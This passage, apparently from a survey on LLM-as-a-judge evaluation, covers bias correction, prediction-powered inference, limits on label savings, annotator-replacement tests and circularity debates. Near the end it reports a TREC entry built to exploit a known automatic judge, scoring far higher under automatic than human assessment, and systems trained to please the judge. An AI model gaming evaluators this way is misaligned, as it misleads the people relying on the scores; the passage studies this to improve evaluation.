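Among the publisher's 200 labelled summaries, people found 20% unfaithful and the judge flagged 24%, which is 4 points more. If the judge also flagged 24% of the other 9,800, the corrected estimate is 24 − 4 = 20%. The same calculation works for scores from 1 to 5 and doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If the judge's average relevance score is 3.6 and people score the labelled summaries 0.3 points higher on average than the judge does, the corrected estimate is 3.6 + 0.3 = 3.9.

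The method is precise when the judge and the humans tend to agree, because the differences between their scores then vary little. If they hardly agree, the judge's verdicts only add noise. A later version gives the judge's part of the estimate a weight λ, from 0 (use only the human labels) to 1 (use the full correction). With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone, although in practice the team has to estimate λ too.

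The table compares the methods on the publisher's summaries.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 verdicts | 24% | ± 0.8 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 20% | ± 5.5 points |
| Error-rate correction | 20% | ± 6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 20% | ± 4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 20% | ± 4.2 points |

The judge alone has by far the narrowest interval, and it excludes the true rate.

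With many unlabelled items, the gain depends only on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

When judge scores and human labels have a correlation of 0.6, combining the scores with 100 labels gives an estimate about as precise as 156 labels alone would. The equivalent is about 110 labels at a correlation of 0.3 and 526 at 0.9. The relevant correlation is among summaries from the system under evaluation. A correlation over all of SummEval's systems can be higher because it also reflects the judge's ability to tell good systems from bad ones.

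A weak correlation can make the method pointless even when the bias is easy to remove. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings in research on occupations. Calibration almost eliminated the average error, but the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By the formula, adding that judge's scores to 100 human labels would be equivalent to having 109 labels. In the study's tests, the typical estimate that used a judge varied as much as one from human labels alone.

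### When the labels come from other summaries

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for the same kind of summaries it evaluates. Suppose the publisher reuses labels from an older batch in which 40% of the summaries were unfaithful and the same judge flagged 38%. The true rate in that batch is 2 points above the judge's, so the method raises the judge's 24% for the current batch to 26%, further from the true 20%. The error-rate correction still gives 20%, because it takes only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old labels, and these haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

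The correction fails if the summarizer starts making different kinds of errors. If a new summarizer makes subtler errors and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the judge flags 18% of its summaries. With the old sensitivity, the formula estimates that 11% contain errors, although the true rate is still 20%. The judge's verdicts alone can't reveal this drop in sensitivity, so a team that replaces its summarizer needs some new human labels.

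Comparing two summarizers creates the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one shared calibration set for both systems by default. Suppose 20% of each system's summaries are unfaithful and the judge's specificity is 0.90 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for one system's errors and 0.60 for the other's. Using a shared sensitivity of 0.75 would give corrected rates of about 25% and 15%, even though the systems are equally faithful. The paper recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system, with confidence intervals, and stating which kinds of randomness each interval includes.

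### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed if it agrees with those labels no more often than the evaluated model is correct. The proof covers yes-or-no labels on a random sample, judges that agree with the labels at least half the time, and any unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts. Under these conditions, the squared correlation ρ² between verdicts and labels is at most 0.5, so the number of labels needed falls by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

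Good summarizers easily meet this condition. Suppose 95% of a system's summaries are faithful, and a judge flags 80% of the unfaithful ones and passes 95% of the faithful ones. The judge agrees with people on about 94% of summaries, but more than half of its flags are false alarms. Combining its scores with 100 human labels gives an estimate only as precise as one from 150 human labels alone. Estimating the 5% rate of unfaithful summaries to within two percentage points takes about 456 labels without the judge and 304 with it.

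The limit does not apply when the judge is clearly better at its task than the evaluated system. For example, GPT-5 Mini judged 86% of QAGS-C summaries correctly, and about half of the summaries in that dataset are unfaithful. If its mistakes were split evenly between missed errors and false alarms, 100 human labels would be worth about 208. Dorner and colleagues also extended the result to judges that give probabilities. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated system, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could at most quadruple the value of the labels.

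In their experiments, gains above a factor of two were rare. On a multiple-choice test, yes-or-no verdicts exceeded that factor only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the gain never reached two. They also cite a 2018 study in which the automatic metrics then available reduced the number of labels needed by only about 10%. The models in these experiments are old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the system it evaluates, and both have improved since.

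The proof shows why high agreement alone is poor evidence for a ranking. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can overstate one system's score by up to ten points and understate another's by the same amount, so it could misrank two systems that are almost 20 points apart. The judge is likely to make more similar errors on similar systems, but only human labels can show whether it does.

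### The alternative annotator test

Correcting an average does not make the individual verdicts better. A team that wants to use the judge's labels as they are, for example in place of a second annotator, has to ask whether the judge labels as well as the people it could hire. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test:

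1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels it too.
2. The test sets one person aside. For each item, it checks whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. It compares how often the judge was at least as close with how often the person was. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a tolerance, ε.
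4. It repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts score a summary 4, 4 and 5 for coherence, and the judge gives it a 4. When the test leaves out the expert who gave the 5, the judge is closer than that expert to the other two scores. When it leaves out one of the experts who gave a 4, the judge and that expert are equally close to the remaining scores.

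The tolerance reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the alternative is an expert, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a tolerance of 0.2 and enough items, a judge that is at least as close on only 65% of items can pass against an expert who is at least as close on 75%. The choice of tolerance can decide the outcome, since the models in the study failed on nearly every dataset when it was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3.

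On eight of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with a plain prompt. SummEval was one of the two exceptions, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the required win rate there on average when the prompt included four worked examples. The results also depended on the criterion. The table shows the plain-prompt results for each criterion, with each judge's Pearson correlation with the experts.

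| Criterion | Judges that passed (of 6) | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 5 | 0.47, passed | 0.17, failed |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.62, failed | 0.10, passed |
| Fluency | 0 | 0.43, failed | 0.16, failed |
| Relevance | 3 | 0.37, failed | 0.16, failed |

Mistral was the worst judge of consistency but the only one to pass the test on it. It gave 97% of summaries a 5, and the experts gave a 5 in 89% of their ratings, so Mistral usually matched them without distinguishing faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. GPT-4o ranked the summaries far better but gave a 5 only 34% of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight when one label dominates. A team that uses the test for faithfulness needs that adjustment and should also check how many unfaithful summaries the judge detects.

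*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most 10%. The judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with each judge's best prompt.

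On SummEval, the experts' alpha was 0.60, so the default margin allows a drop to about 0.56. Replacing one expert with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, which is too low to pass. Since these experts had seen each other's scores, a new human annotator working alone might also have lowered alpha.

One of the 20 datasets, a set of images, has independently known correct answers, so it can be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when alpha falls below 0.1.

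Both tests show that a judge can sometimes replace an annotator, but they require human labels. Three annotators each labeling 100 summaries would produce 300 labels, a small number for a project that would otherwise need thousands. A pass applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of summary tested, and a team still has to monitor the judge for later changes, for example with the anchors described in *Who Drifted*.

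### Positions on replacing human labels

Researchers who evaluate search engines also debate whether models can replace people in labelling whether a document is relevant to a query. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes opinions ranging from complete rejection of model labels to the claim that they can fully replace human ones.

The case for replacing human labels entirely is strongest where the available ones are poor. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, researchers who checked labels against searchers' feedback found a model substantially more accurate than hired assessors. At TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, model labels ranked the systems in much the same order as human labels, and having people edit the model's labels had no obvious benefit. SummEval's crowd ratings barely distinguish good systems from bad ones, which supports the same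 argument for summaries. But Bing still has trained people check the model's labels regularly, so it has not replaced human labels entirely.

Opponents of replacing human judges with language models argue that the practice is circular. A search engine that uses a language model to rank documents is already estimating their relevance, which is also the judge's task. If the same model does both, its ranking will look nearly perfect even where it is wrong. Training the search engine on the judge's labels makes this worse, because the engine learns to return documents the judge rates highly. A new method that finds relevant documents the model does not recognise as relevant would score lower for finding them.

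Balog and colleagues found evidence for part of this argument. Their judges significantly favoured search systems based on language models, and often failed to detect small but real differences between systems. They also describe a TREC entry built to exploit a publicly known automatic judge. The entry came fifth under automatic evaluation and 28th under human assessment. However, they found no bias towards AI-written documents in a preliminary test, so the circularity may affect some uses of a judge more than others.

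Evaluation becomes circular when a publisher uses the same judge to screen draft summaries and to measure the error rate of those it publishes. Suppose 20% of drafts are unfaithful, and the publisher rejects every draft flagged by a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. About 5% of the published summaries will be unfaithful. If the judge's verdicts are repeatable, the measured rate will be 0%, because the judge has already passed all of these summaries. Using another judge that tends to miss the same errors would also underestimate the rate.

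Calderon and colleagues take a middle position, that a judge may replace annotators once it has passed a test on the task at hand. Dorner and colleagues argue that a judge supplements human labels and may halve the number needed, but that a team evaluating the best systems still needs roughly as many as it would without a judge. The evidence on summaries favours these conditional positions over either extreme, at least for measuring how often a system is unfaithful. A judge's error rates vary too much between systems and kinds of mistake for a team to assume them without measuring, but a few hundred human labels are enough for a rough estimate.

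*EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, calls human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended tasks, but acknowledges two limits. A different panel would produce different numbers, and adding new models becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable.

The labels in a correction sample need checking as well. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a judging method called JEV with GPT-6 on 240 answers from HaluEval. JEV was slightly more accurate on the supplied labels (87.5% against 86.7%). After people reviewed selected cases and corrected 28 labels, GPT-6 was more accurate (98.3% against 95.8%). If a review covers only cases where the judge and the label disagree, its corrections can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it, so the review also needs a random sample of cases where they agree.
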